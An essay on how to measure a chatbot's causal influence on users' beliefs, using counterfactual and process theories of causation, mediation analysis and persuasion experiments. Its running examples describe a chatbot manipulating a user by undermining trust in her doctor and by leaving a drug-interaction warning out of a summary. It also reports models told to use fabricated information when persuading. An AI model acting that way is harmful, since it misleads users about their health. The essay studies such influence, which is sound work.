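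Researchers still disagree about how to measure information flow. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy credits one source with influence that sources have only jointly. Suppose a user sometimes asks "Is it safe?" and sometimes "Is it dangerous?", and the chatbot answers "yes" or "no" at random. The question and answer together determine what she will conclude, but neither alone reveals it, and transfer entropy assigns the whole bit of information to the answer. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) lists properties that a measure of causal strength should have and finds that both transfer entropy and information flow lack some of them, even in diagrams with three variables or fewer. The paper's alternative, which also relies on interventions, treats each arrow in the diagram as a communication channel, disrupts it, and measures how much the overall probabilities change.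 *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) proposes another measure because the usual ones don't necessarily reflect the causal nature of a flow.

### Information that crosses a person's boundary

Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, have tried to define manipulation as a kind of information flow. In a discussion below *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Everitt, Ward and colleagues, 2023), Chris Lakin compared a person to a bacterium. A bacterium uses channels in its membrane to control much of what enters, but a needle can bypass those channels by piercing the membrane. Lakin proposed that irresistible manipulation pierces a person's boundary in a similar way.

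The technical name for such a boundary is a Markov blanket. It is a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings, so that once we know those variables, the surroundings tell us nothing more about what is inside. Lakin drew on a formula by Andrew Critch, whose *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines the boundaries of living things as approximate Markov blankets. At each moment, the amount of infiltration is

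I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)

where E is the environment, P is what the person perceives, A is her actions and V is everything inside her. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one set of variables reveals about another. The formula gives the information about the environment that turns up in her next state and actions beyond what her present state and perceptions already account for.

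This is transfer entropy from the environment to the person, conditioned also on her perceptions. It uses only the probabilities of different histories, not interventions, so it has the same weakness that the copying example shows.

The definition has a more basic problem with chatbots. A text message reaches a person only through perception, so if P includes everything she reads, infiltration is zero for both a fair argument and a groundless smear. Lakin therefore counted a person's interpretation of what she perceives as part of the boundary. Everitt objected that it is hard to define the boundary so that covert influence bypasses it but other information arriving through the same eyes and ears does not. This objection seems decisive for now, because a researcher could place the boundary correctly only if she already knew which messages bypass a user's reasoning, and the definition was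 supposed to tell her that. Even a correctly placed boundary would miss lies supported by false evidence that a user considers carefully and accepts.

### Tracing a belief back to a conversation

To trace this chain in practice, an investigator could ask the user why she believes the supplement is safe, then search the transcript for the same reasons or the same distinctive wording. The investigator could also check whether the user opened a link that the chatbot supplied.

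A persuasive chatbot may make dozens of claims in one conversation, so a user's reason could well match one of them even if she had learned it elsewhere. Asking for her reasons both before and after the conversation helps, because a reason that matches the transcript is better evidence of influence if she gave it only afterwards. Rare details are better evidence than common ones, and a mistake such as the Bergen trial may be the best evidence, because she is unlikely to have picked it up anywhere else.

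The investigator should also check who used the words first, since chatbots often repeat what users tell them. Even if the AI introduced the wording, the user may already have held the belief. For example, a participant in Costello and colleagues' experiments who later repeated the model's summary of her conspiracy theory would be using its words for a belief she held before the conversation.

Ay and Polani describe a more controlled method, based on how hydrologists trace a river's flow by adding a dye not naturally found in it and looking for the dye downstream. A researcher could have a chatbot choose at random between two harmless examples when it explains how a supplement works. If 40 of every 100 users who saw the first example later used it to explain their belief, compared with 2 of every 100 who saw the second, then at least 38 in every 100 picked it up because of the chatbot. But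 this is a randomised experiment, and the inference relies on comparing what users wrote with what they would have written after seeing the other example. Ay and Polani also warn that information, unlike water, isn't additive, so a researcher can't work out its undisturbed flow simply from what happens to an added signal.

Even a perfect match shows only that something from the conversation reached the user's explanation of her belief, and that explanation may not be why she believes it. She may have trusted the supplement already and borrowed the chatbot's argument because it sounded better than her own. People can also forget an argument but keep the belief it gave them. In the supplement example, a single round of questions would not reveal the chatbot's role, because the user would cite the forum. An investigator would have to ask why she went to the forum, then why she stopped trusting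 her doctor, and would have to rely on her memory for the answers.

Tracing the causal chain is most useful for finding out how a chatbot influenced someone's belief once there is other evidence that it did. It can't show how much of the person's confidence in that belief came from the chatbot.

### What the chatbot leaves out

Omissions are the hardest cases for the process account. Suppose a user has read about a supplement on a forum and has credence 0.7 that it is safe for her. She asks a chatbot to summarise a letter from her doctor. The letter warns that the supplement interacts badly with a drug she takes, but the summary leaves this out. Her credence stays at 0.7, whereas it would have fallen to 0.2 if the summary had included the warning. On the counterfactual account, with a complete summary as the comparison, the omission raised her credence by 0.5. But there is no causal chain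 from the missing warning to her belief, because the summary has no words about the interaction from which a chain could start.

A process theorist might look for a chain that starts with the words the chatbot did write. Perhaps the fluent summary persuaded the user that she didn't need to read the letter. But that chain ends with an absence: she didn't read the warning. On Hall's analysis an absence can't produce anything, and with a modest assumption about the laws of nature, he also proves that nothing can produce an absence.

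When Costello and colleagues limited a chatbot to accurate arguments, it still promoted conspiracy theories to participants, partly by leaving out context. The process account detects some influence because the chatbot told participants suggestive facts, but it can't show how much of the effect came from the missing context. To find out, a researcher would have to restore the context and measure belief again.

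Dowe answers that omissions are not causes. He calls their relation to outcomes quasi-causation, which he describes as essentially "the mere possibility of genuine causation". In the simplest cases, an omission quasi-causes an outcome if some actual process caused the outcome and the omitted act would have prevented the outcome by interacting with that process. In the example, the forum posts caused the user's belief, and a summary containing the warning would have undermined it.

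Dowe gives two reasons why people so often confuse causation with quasi-causation. First, it is often hard to tell which relation is present. On Dowe's view, holding someone's head under water only quasi-causes her death, because it works by keeping oxygen from her, even though it seems a clear case of causation. Second, the two relations play much the same part in practice. Both can serve as means to an end and as evidence, both help to explain what happened, and arguably both matter in the same way for moral responsibility. Dowe concludes that the distinction is important only in metaphysics.

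When the aim is to measure influence, this reply concedes nearly everything to the counterfactual account. If quasi-causation matters as much as causation to a user, a company or a court, then a measure of a chatbot's influence has to include it, and Dowe defines it counterfactually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar criticism from Jonathan Schaffer, who argues that if quasi-causation plays the same role as causation, it deserves the name at least as much. Schaffer also objects that Dowe's theory describes causation only in the actual world, so it can't explain what "would have prevented" means in a merely possible one. That problem is less pressing for chatbots, because an experimenter can actually give the complete summary to other users and observe the result.

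Hall's reply is more convincing. He accepts that omissions are causes, but only in the sense of dependence. The forum produced the user's belief, and the belief also depends on what the summary left out. The two claims are compatible, and anyone who wants to know what happened to the user needs both. Which one matters more depends on the decision. Hall points out that a player who cares only about her team winning should stay on the bench if the team is more likely to win without her, even though she can help to produce a win only by playing. Similarly, a hospital that wants patients to end up with accurate beliefs should choose between two chatbots by comparing the beliefs patients would have after using each one, whether or not the chatbot's words produced them.

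Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the process account covers all influence. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, similarly concludes that none of the main theories of causation gives a complete analysis, though some complement each other. Hall also admits that the line between production and dependence can move with the level of description. If a chatbot refutes a rumour that a supplement is dangerous, we can say that its argument produced the user's new confidence. In a more detailed description, the argument may only have removed a doubt that was holding back confidence she already had from the forum. Researchers who use the process account therefore have to state which steps they are counting.

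The counterfactual account also has trouble with omissions, because it counts too many of them as causes. Hall notes that his typing depends on a meteorite not hitting his house. Similarly, any chatbot the user consulted that week, even for a recipe, could have warned her about the supplement but didn't. Dowe suggests that people single out some omissions because of what someone knew, intended or had a duty to do. By that standard, the summary's omission matters because the chatbot had been given the warning and the user had asked what the letter said. Neither the size of the effect nor the chain of events explains why that omission counts and the recipe chatbot's does not.

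## Effects measured route by route: a combination of the two accounts

Researchers can combine the two accounts by applying the counterfactual comparison to one route at a time. For example, they can ask how much a conversation would have changed a user's belief if it had worked only by lowering her trust in her doctor, or only through the facts the chatbot gave her.

Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* describes the usual example, a medical case that Hesslow published in the 1970s. Contraceptive pills produce a chemical in the blood that raises the risk of thrombosis, a dangerous clot. Pregnancy raises the risk too, so the pills also lower it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects were the same size, women on the pill would get thrombosis as often as other women, and a study comparing the two groups would show no effect. That result would mislead a woman who couldn't become pregnant,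 because for her the pill would only add risk.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave general definitions of the effects along separate routes. One of its illustrations is an American discrimination case in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". This question is about the direct effect of race and leaves out any effect that race has on hiring through the applicant's qualifications.

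In the supplement example, let D be 1 if the chatbot casts doubt on the doctor and 0 if it doesn't. Let M be 1 if the user loses trust in the doctor and 0 if she keeps it. Y(d, m) is the credence she would have if an experimenter set D to d and M to m, and M(d) is the value M would take if the experimenter set only D, to d. E is again the average over users.

The controlled direct effect is the effect of casting doubt when everyone's trust is fixed at the same value m:

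CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

The natural direct effect doesn't force everyone into the same state. Each user's trust stays as it would have been if the chatbot had not cast doubt:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The natural indirect effect changes only her trust. The chatbot casts no doubt, but each user has the trust she would have had if it did:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Fixing a user's trust closes the route through trust, but the direct route has no variable on it to fix, so there is no controlled indirect effect.

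Pearl shows that the natural effects have practical uses, even though they may look contrived. He imagines a company that wants to remove a drug's side effect, a headache that patients treat with aspirin, and needs to know whether the drug would still work. A developer might consider rewriting a chatbot's remarks so that they no longer reduce users' trust in their doctors. Some users would still lose trust for other reasons. The natural direct effect predicts how the rewritten chatbot would affect this mixed population, whereas a controlled direct effect describes a world in which all users trust their doctors or none do.

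A path-specific effect extends the idea to any set of routes. Researchers let the chatbot's remarks act along the chosen routes and keep every other route as it would have been without the remarks. They then compare the resulting credence with the credence the user would have had without any remarks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training AI systems on effects of this kind.

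"Direct" means only that the route passes through none of the intermediate steps shown in the diagram. If researchers left trust out of the diagram, they would count the whole effect of the chatbot's remarks as direct.

### Two effects that add up to zero

In the original supplement example, average credence was 0.54 with the doubts and 0.38 without them, a total effect of +0.16. The doubts affect credence only through trust. If users heard the doubts but their trust stayed as it would have been without them, average credence would still be 0.38, so the natural direct effect is 0. If users didn't hear the doubts but their trust was as it would have been after hearing them, average credence would be 0.54, so the natural indirect effect is 0.54 − 0.38 = +0.16.

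Now suppose that whenever the chatbot casts doubt on the doctor, it also accurately warns that the supplement can react badly with some common medicines. The warning lowers the user's credence by 0.16, whatever she reads afterwards. D = 1 now means that the chatbot does both things, and D = 0 means that it does neither.

| Her final credence | She loses trust in the doctor | She keeps her trust |
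|---|---|---|
| Neither doubts nor warning | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Doubts and warning | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The probability of losing trust is still 0.6 with the doubts and 0.2 without them, so:

- Total effect: (0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.14) − 0.38 = 0.38 − 0.38 = 0
- Natural direct effect: (0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.14) − 0.38 = 0.22 − 0.38 = −0.16
- Natural indirect effect: (0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30) − 0.38 = 0.54 − 0.38 = +0.16

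If the chatbot's developer removed the doubts and kept the warning, average credence would fall to 0.22. But a trial that reported only the average total effect would show no influence on what users believe about the supplement, so the developer would have no reason to change anything. The warning is the chatbot's most useful contribution, but in such a trial it would only hide the effect of the doubts.

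The zero effect also depends on reporting the average. With the doubts and the warning, 60 users in 100 end at 0.54, just above the halfway mark, compared with 20 in 100 who end above it otherwise. Researchers who counted believers would therefore find 40 more in every 100. They would miss the warning and might conclude that the chatbot was simply promoting the supplement.

Effects can also cancel within a single person. Take a user who would lose trust in her doctor only if the chatbot cast doubt. The loss of trust raises her credence by 0.40 and the warning lowers it by 0.16, so she ends 0.24 higher than she otherwise would. If the warning had lowered her credence by 0.40 instead, she would have ended at 0.30 with or without the chatbot's remarks. The simple counterfactual account then implies that the remarks had no influence on her belief, even though they made her lose trust in her doctor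 and taught her something true about the supplement. That answer is enough for someone who only wants to know where she ended up, but it is a poor basis for judging the chatbot.

Philosophers took some time to distinguish this kind of cancelling from differences between people. As Weinberger recounts, Nancy Cartwright tried to explain the pill's double effect by sorting women according to which route had operated in them. Ellery Eells replied that there is no population in which the pill is causally relevant to thrombosis in two ways. Weinberger argues that both were wrong to look for the two effects in groups of women, because Pearl's definitions compare different settings of the intermediate step for the same individual and so would apply even if everyone were exactly alike.

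### When the parts don't add up

In the example with the warning, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the warning lowers everyone's credence by the same amount. Pearl shows that they always add up in linear models, where each cause contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. With beliefs, the effect of one cause often depends on the others, so the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total.

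Suppose users who have lost trust in their doctors rely more on the chatbot. The warning lowers their credence by 0.30, from 0.70 to 0.40. It lowers the credence of users who still trust their doctors by only 0.10, from 0.30 to 0.20.

| Effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Total effect | −0.06 |
| Natural indirect effect | +0.16 |
| Controlled direct effect if everyone loses trust | −0.30 |
| Controlled direct effect if everyone keeps trust | −0.10 |
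| Natural direct effect, with trust as it would be without the doubts | −0.14 |
| Direct effect, with trust as it would be after the doubts | −0.22 |

The natural direct effect is a weighted average of the two controlled ones: 0.2 × −0.30 + 0.8 × −0.10 = −0.14. Adding the natural indirect effect of +0.16 gives +0.02, which wrongly implies that the chatbot raised average credence when it lowered it. The total is correct only if the indirect effect is added to the other direct effect: −0.22 + 0.16 = −0.06. Pearl proves that, in general, the total equals the indirect effect of introducing the remarks minus the direct effect of withdrawing them while trust stays at the level they produced.

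Both direct effects are legitimate, but they measure different things. The −0.14 is what Weinberger calls a "sufficient" direct effect. It is how much the chatbot's remarks would change the credence of a user who hasn't talked with it if they left her trust alone. The −0.22 is a "necessary" direct effect. It is the difference between the current credence of a user who has heard the remarks and the credence she would have if she had not heard them but her trust had still ended up where it is now. A claim that lost trust accounts for a certain share of a chatbot's influence therefore means little unless researchers state which comparison they made.

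### Why randomising the chatbot isn't enough

These examples gave the numbers, but an experimenter has to estimate them. A simple randomised trial lets her estimate how the chatbot's remarks affect users' trust and beliefs, but not how losing trust affects belief, because the trial doesn't randomise which users lose trust.

The resulting mistakes can be serious. Imagine that nothing the chatbot writes, and no change in trust, has any effect on what users believe about the supplement. Half of them are suspicious of official medicine and have credence 0.7 whatever happens. The other half have credence 0.3 whatever happens. Suspicion also makes people quicker to give up on a doctor:

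| Share who lose trust | Suspicious users | Other users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot casts doubt | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Chatbot doesn't cast doubt | 40% | 0% | 20% |

Among users who heard the doubts, those who lost trust have an average credence of 0.60 and those who kept it 0.35. Among users who didn't hear them, the averages are 0.70 and 0.45. The gap is 0.25 in both groups, and it exists only because suspicious users are more likely to lose trust. Researchers who mistook this gap for an effect of lost trust would multiply it by the 0.4 rise in the probability of losing trust and report an indirect effect of +0.10. Since the total effect is zero, they would also report a direct effect of −0.10, although both effects are actually zero.

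To rule out this error, researchers usually assume what statisticians call sequential ignorability. First, among users with the same background characteristics, the version of the chatbot a user gets must be unrelated to how she would respond to it. Second, among such users who also got the same version, whether a user loses trust must be unrelated to what she would believe if she lost it or kept it. Randomly assigning the chatbot version guarantees the first condition but not the second. In the example, the second holds only if researchers measured suspicion and compared suspicious users with one another. They would also have to measure it before the conversation, because the chatbot might itself make people suspicious.

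Pearl states the central requirement in terms of counterfactuals. Y(1, m) must be independent of M(0), given background characteristics W that neither the remarks nor the loss of trust affects. This means that, at any fixed level of trust, what a user would believe after hearing the doubts must be unrelated to the trust she would have had without hearing them. Nobody can check this directly, because the same user can't be observed both with and without hearing the doubts.

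Researchers could try to randomise trust as well, perhaps by sending half the users a letter in which an independent body vouches for the doctor. If the letter set every user's trust to a chosen level, researchers could estimate the controlled direct effects without the second part of the assumption. But the letter would reassure only some users, and it might also change users' views of medicine in general.

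### Routes that part inside the user

Even an experimenter who can set every variable in the diagram can't separate some routes. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved exactly when this happens. The problem arises when a route the researchers want to measure and a route they want to exclude run through the same intermediate step and separate only afterwards. Along one route, the step has to take the value it would have if the chatbot had made its remarks, and along the other, the value it would have if the chatbot hadn't. Avin and colleagues call such a step a recanting witness, after a witness who changes her story.

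Lost trust could easily be one, since a user who stops trusting her doctor may both turn to the forum and rely more on what the chatbot tells her. Suppose the chatbot gives every user the same reassuring facts about the supplement but casts doubt on the doctor in only some conversations. Users who lose trust in the doctor read the forum and rely on the chatbot's facts, while users who keep that trust ask the doctor and discount what the chatbot said.

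| Her final credence | She relies on the chatbot's facts | She discounts them |
|---|---|---|
| She reads the forum | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| She asks her doctor | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The doctor's answer settles the matter, so the chatbot's facts make a difference only to someone who reads the forum. The total effect of the doubts is still 0.16. To find out how much of it comes from the change in where users read, researchers would have to give each user the source she would choose after hearing the doubts, but the reliance on the chatbot she would have had without them:

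E[Y(S(1), R(0))] − E[Y(S(0), R(0))]

Here S is the source she reads and R is whether she relies on the chatbot's facts. The first term depends on how many users would lose trust in both cases, in one case only, or in neither, and experiments don't reveal this. The earlier patterns A and B both fit the experimental results. In A, 20 users in 100 always lose trust and 40 lose it only after hearing the doubts, while in B, 60 lose it only after hearing the doubts and 20 only without them. The effect through the choice of source is different in each:

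- Pattern A: (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3) − 0.38 = 0.46 − 0.38 = 0.08
- Pattern B: (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3) − 0.38 = 0.42 − 0.38 = 0.04

An experimenter who set trust, source and reliance in every possible combination would still get the same results under both patterns. She could nevertheless report that the effect lies between 4 and 8 points, because A and B are the two extremes. If she assumed that criticism of a doctor never makes anyone side with him, only pattern A would remain. And if the forum had raised credence by the same amount whether or not users relied on the chatbot, the effect would have been the same under both patterns. Avin and colleagues likewise note that their result does not apply to linear models.

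Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads patients to take antibiotics, so no experiment can show how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without the drug. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in their diagram headaches affect survival only through the painkillers patients take for them.

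Avin and colleagues also show that every path-specific effect that experiments can recover is equivalent to one in which researchers close only arrows that leave the original cause. Experiments can therefore separate routes that split at the chatbot's messages, provided that nothing unmeasured affects several of the variables at once. Researchers often want to separate routes that split inside the user, which is much harder. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes studies that aim to isolate everything passing through the later of two linked steps, even though the earlier step also affects the outcome by itself.

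### Experiments that vary the messages

Researchers have made most progress by changing what the chatbot writes. In the study of 76,977 people, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions. These included presenting plenty of facts and evidence, telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, drawing out the person's views before arguing, and a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing people out both did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the person added only about 0.4 points, though many researchers had feared this would be especially powerful. Because of random assignment, these effects can be reliably attributed to the instructions and the information.

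To find the route, Hackenburg and colleagues then had GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims also produced larger changes in opinion, and each additional claim corresponded to a further 0.30 points. The correlation was 0.76, though its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

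But the experiment randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to present evidence may also write longer replies, sound more expert, or ask fewer questions. Reading the 0.30 points as the effect of one more claim assumes that these other changes either don't affect beliefs or aren't correlated with the number of claims.

Another part of the study casts some doubt on that assumption. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade a person most, then had the chatbot write at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one with the highest prediction. With open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of the gain. The rest must have come from unusually good claims or from something else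 about the selected replies. The number of claims probably explains some of a chatbot's persuasiveness, but not all of it.

False claims raise a similar problem. The instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Inaccuracy might have helped it persuade people, or it might have been a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than under the standard instruction to use facts. This suggests that inaccuracy was a by-product, but the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. Comparing all the conditions gives somewhat better evidence, since inaccurate claims didn't predict larger effects after controlling for the total number of claims.

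*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* reports an experiment that comes closer to randomising a single feature of a message. In it, 304 Americans judged factual statements and opinions on a slider, read an AI-generated reply, and judged them again. The replies varied in detail and tone. A brief reply had one source and one key fact, while a detailed one had at least two of each, as well as statistics. The tone was hesitant, neutral or emphatic, and the researchers had a model rewrite the neutral replies in the other two tones without changing their content.

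Among replies in a hesitant tone, detailed ones moved people an estimated 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than brief ones. Among brief replies, a neutral tone moved people an estimated 5.8 points further than a hesitant tone, and an emphatic tone 3.4 points further. The experiment found no significant interaction between detail and tone. Participants saw randomly chosen replies, so these differences are effects of the replies' detail and tone. The experiment didn't measure the effect of using the AI at all, because every participant read an AI reply to every statement. Detailed replies also combined sources, facts and statistics, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

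The same experiment measured an intermediate step by recording which side participants thought the AI had taken. Participants got this wrong in about 10% of trials. When they did, they moved away from the AI's actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% when they understood it correctly. Misreading is an obvious way for a reply to have the opposite of its intended effect, but the experiment did not randomise who misread the replies. People with weaker initial opinions were more likely both to misread a reply and to move away from the AI's position. The analysis adjusted for this, but other differences between readers may remain. Participants also reported the AI's position on the same page as their revised belief, so some may have inferred it from the belief they had settled on. These problems are unlikely to explain the entire gap of 62 percentage points, but they mean that the gap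 can't be taken as the size of the effect of misreading.

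## Beliefs that would have arisen anyway

A chatbot's total effect on a belief can be zero because it affects the belief in two ways that cancel out, or because something else would have produced the same belief. The counterfactual and process-based accounts differ in the second case.

Take a user in the supplement example who will stop trusting her doctor as soon as anyone gives her serious doubts about him. She will then read the forum and end up with credence 0.7 that the supplement is safe. One morning the chatbot raises such doubts. Her brother has the same doubts and plans to tell her about them later that day. Consider two ways the day might go:

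- The cancelled call: At noon she shows her brother the conversation. He sees that the chatbot has already raised his doubts and decides not to phone. In the afternoon she thinks over the chatbot's remarks and stops trusting the doctor.
- The late message: Her brother knows nothing about the conversation. She thinks over the chatbot's remarks and stops trusting the doctor at three o'clock. At four, her brother's message arrives.

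The user's brother would have changed her mind if the chatbot hadn't. A week later her credence is 0.7, and it would have been 0.7 without the chatbot's remarks, so the individual effect is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. On the simple counterfactual account, the chatbot had no influence on her belief. On the process account it did, because a connected chain runs from its remarks, through her loss of trust and the forum, to her belief.

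Lewis calls this redundant causation, meaning that two potential causes were present and either would have been enough. The chatbot's remarks are the pre-empting cause and the brother's doubts are the backup. The cancelled call is a case of early pre-emption, because the backup is cut off before the effect occurs. The late message is a case of late pre-emption, because the backup fails only because the effect has already occurred. Lewis thought an analysis of causation must give the right answer when people's judgement is this clear, and defenders of the counterfactual approach have tried several repairs.

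### Chains of dependence

Lewis's 1973 theory already contained one repair, because it counted a chain of events, each dependent on the one before, as causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other holds back when he sees her pull the trigger. The dictator would have died even without her, but his death depends on her bullet in mid-flight, because by then her partner has given up. The bullet's flight depends on her having taken aim.

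The cancelled call has the same structure. Without the chatbot's remarks, the user would not have spent the afternoon thinking about them. By that afternoon her brother had already decided not to phone, and Lewis's comparison holds earlier events fixed. So if she hadn't thought about the remarks, she would have kept trusting the doctor.

This repair doesn't work when the message arrives late. If the user hadn't thought about the chatbot's remarks, her brother's message would have ended her trust an hour later, and she would have reached the same belief. Whether she lost her trust didn't depend on any event that the remarks caused, so the chain is incomplete.

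### Whether, when and how

Without the chatbot, the user would have lost her trust at four o'clock instead of three. One could count this as a different loss of trust, so that the one at three did depend on the chatbot. Lewis objects that people don't normally talk this way, since they readily say that the same event might have happened a little later.

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis instead extends the kinds of dependence that count as causal. L. A. Paul had proposed that a cause can make its effect happen earlier than it otherwise would. Lewis also counts causes that make it happen later or in a different manner. On this account, the chatbot caused the loss of trust by making it happen earlier, whereas the brother's message changed neither its time nor its manner.

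But almost anything can slightly change when an event happens. Lewis notes that if poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count among the causes of his death. A slow internet connection that delayed the chatbot's reply would also count as a cause of the user's distrust.

Lewis replies that one event can be more of a cause than another, and he compares a range of alternatives to the cause instead of simply removing it. In his technical sense, one event influences another if a substantial range of fairly similar alternatives to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second occurred. If the chatbot had accused the doctor of overcharging rather than carelessness, the user would have distrusted him for a different reason. Similar changes to her brother's message would have made almost no difference, because it reached her after she had made up her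 mind.

The new definition also covers cases in which nothing interrupts the backup. In Lewis's example, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who always obey the senior officer. The soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. A user who reads doubts about her doctor from the chatbot and her brother at the same time, but always follows the chatbot when they disagree, is like these soldiers. Removing either source would leave her belief unchanged, but only the chatbot could have changed her mind by vouching for the doctor.

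A researcher could apply this test by varying a chatbot's wording, but would need to measure more than the final belief. A week after the late message, the user's credence is 0.7 whether she lost her trust at three or at four, and whether she thinks the doctor careless or greedy. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, object similarly to basing causation on hastening or delaying. In their example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Joe can't drink from the bottle on Tuesday night because of Suzy's throw, although Billy's rock would have left him without his drink at exactly the same time and in the same way. *Avoiding Late Preemption with the Right Kind of Influence* (2019) also argues that late pre-emption remains a problem for Lewis's revised theory.

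### Holding the backup fixed

Halpern and Pearl's own solution is to test for dependence while holding some other facts fixed. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. Let X be the possible cause, x the value it actually had, and E the effect. Then X = x is an actual cause of E in a given causal model if it meets three conditions:

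1. X = x and E both occurred.
2. There is some set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that E would not have occurred if X had taken some other value x′ while W kept its actual values w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬E, where ¬E means "not E".
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. This prevents "the chatbot cast doubt and mentioned the weather" from counting as a cause when the doubt was enough.

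In the cancelled-call case, the brother did not phone. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the chatbot's remarks, the user keeps her trust and ends at 0.3. The remarks therefore caused her belief.

The late message needs a more detailed model, because the brother's message really did arrive. Holding its arrival fixed would still leave the user at 0.7. We have to add what each source did to her trust:

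| | What happened | No remarks from the chatbot, brother's effect held fixed | No message from her brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot casts doubt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brother's message arrives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbot's remarks end her trust | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brother's message ends her trust | No | No (held fixed) | No |
| Her final credence | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Her belief depends on the chatbot if we hold fixed that her brother in fact had no effect on what she believed. We cannot make her belief depend on her brother's message by holding fixed any fact about the actual case. The definition therefore gives the intuitive answer for both the cancelled call and the late message.

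Halpern and Pearl's earlier version also allows changes to the facts, such as supposing that the brother sent no message. Without an extra condition, the same reasoning would make the brother a cause, because his message would be decisive if the chatbot were silent. The definition therefore also requires that, with the chatbot silent, the effect still occur when the steps between his message and the effect are set to their actual values. His message didn't actually end her trust, and with that fact held fixed she keeps trusting the doctor, so the message fails the test.

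The two versions differ about overdetermination, in which neither cause pre-empts the other. Suppose the user reads the chatbot's remarks and her brother's message together, and either alone would have convinced her. Each source is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's version, while under Halpern's the two together are the cause and each is only part of it, unless the model includes more detail about how they worked. Lewis sets such cases aside because people have no clear view about them.

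The late message requires us to imagine an odd case. The chatbot stays silent and the brother's message reaches a user who still trusts her doctor, yet the message doesn't change her mind, although we assumed it would. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) acknowledge that one may want to exclude the equivalent case for the bottle, where Billy's perfectly aimed rock somehow misses.

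A stronger objection from a defender of the process account is that these repairs reintroduce the actual process. To fill in the table, a researcher must already know that the chatbot's remarks ended the user's trust and her brother's message didn't, which is what the researcher wanted to find out. Halpern and Pearl themselves describe the variables between cause and effect as the "active causal process", and say that their definition has features of both dependence and production.

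They anticipate the objection that they have built the answer into the model, and reply with another model that records only what happens at each time. In the user's case, this model would need a general rule that a person who still has trust loses it when she hears serious doubts. That rule and the order of the messages are enough to identify the chatbot as the cause, without first deciding which source changed the user's mind.

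This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, but it supports the process theorist's main point. The order of events and the rule for how a person loses trust are facts about the process, and researchers can't learn them from a trial that compares final beliefs. To identify the chatbot's contribution with the repaired counterfactual account, researchers need to know the steps that led to the belief. The main attraction of the simple account was that they didn't.

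Evidence about those steps has to distinguish between the two possible causes. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a murder trial in which the evidence shows that the bullet entered the victim from the left, where one suspect stood, rather than from the right. For the late message, useful evidence might be a note from half past three in which the user already says she distrusts her doctor.

### Thirty believers or a hundred

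The two accounts can give very different counts of the people a chatbot has influenced. Suppose a chatbot persuades 100 users that the supplement is safe, raising each user's credence from 0.3 to 0.7. Without the chatbot, 70 of them would have met the same claim elsewhere within a month and found it just as convincing. On the simple counterfactual account, the chatbot influenced the end-of-month beliefs of only the other 30 users, while on the process account it influenced all 100.

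A randomised trial that measured beliefs after a month would support the lower figure. It would find that all the chatbot's users held the belief, compared with 70% of people without it. The average effect on credence would be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, even though every user's credence rose by 0.4 during her conversation with the chatbot.

The right number for predicting what would happen if the developer removed the claim is 30. A health agency that used the process count would overestimate the number of people spared the belief by more than a factor of three. The figure of 30 depends on the other sources staying as they are. If those sources picked up the claim from the chatbot, removing it there might eventually prevent more than 30 people from believing it.

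Responsibility is harder to determine. Courts commonly use a "but-for" test, which is met if the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's act. This test points to 30. But Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing on a house. The first to arrive burns it down, and the other would have done so soon afterwards. They say many juries would call the first fire the actual cause of the damage.

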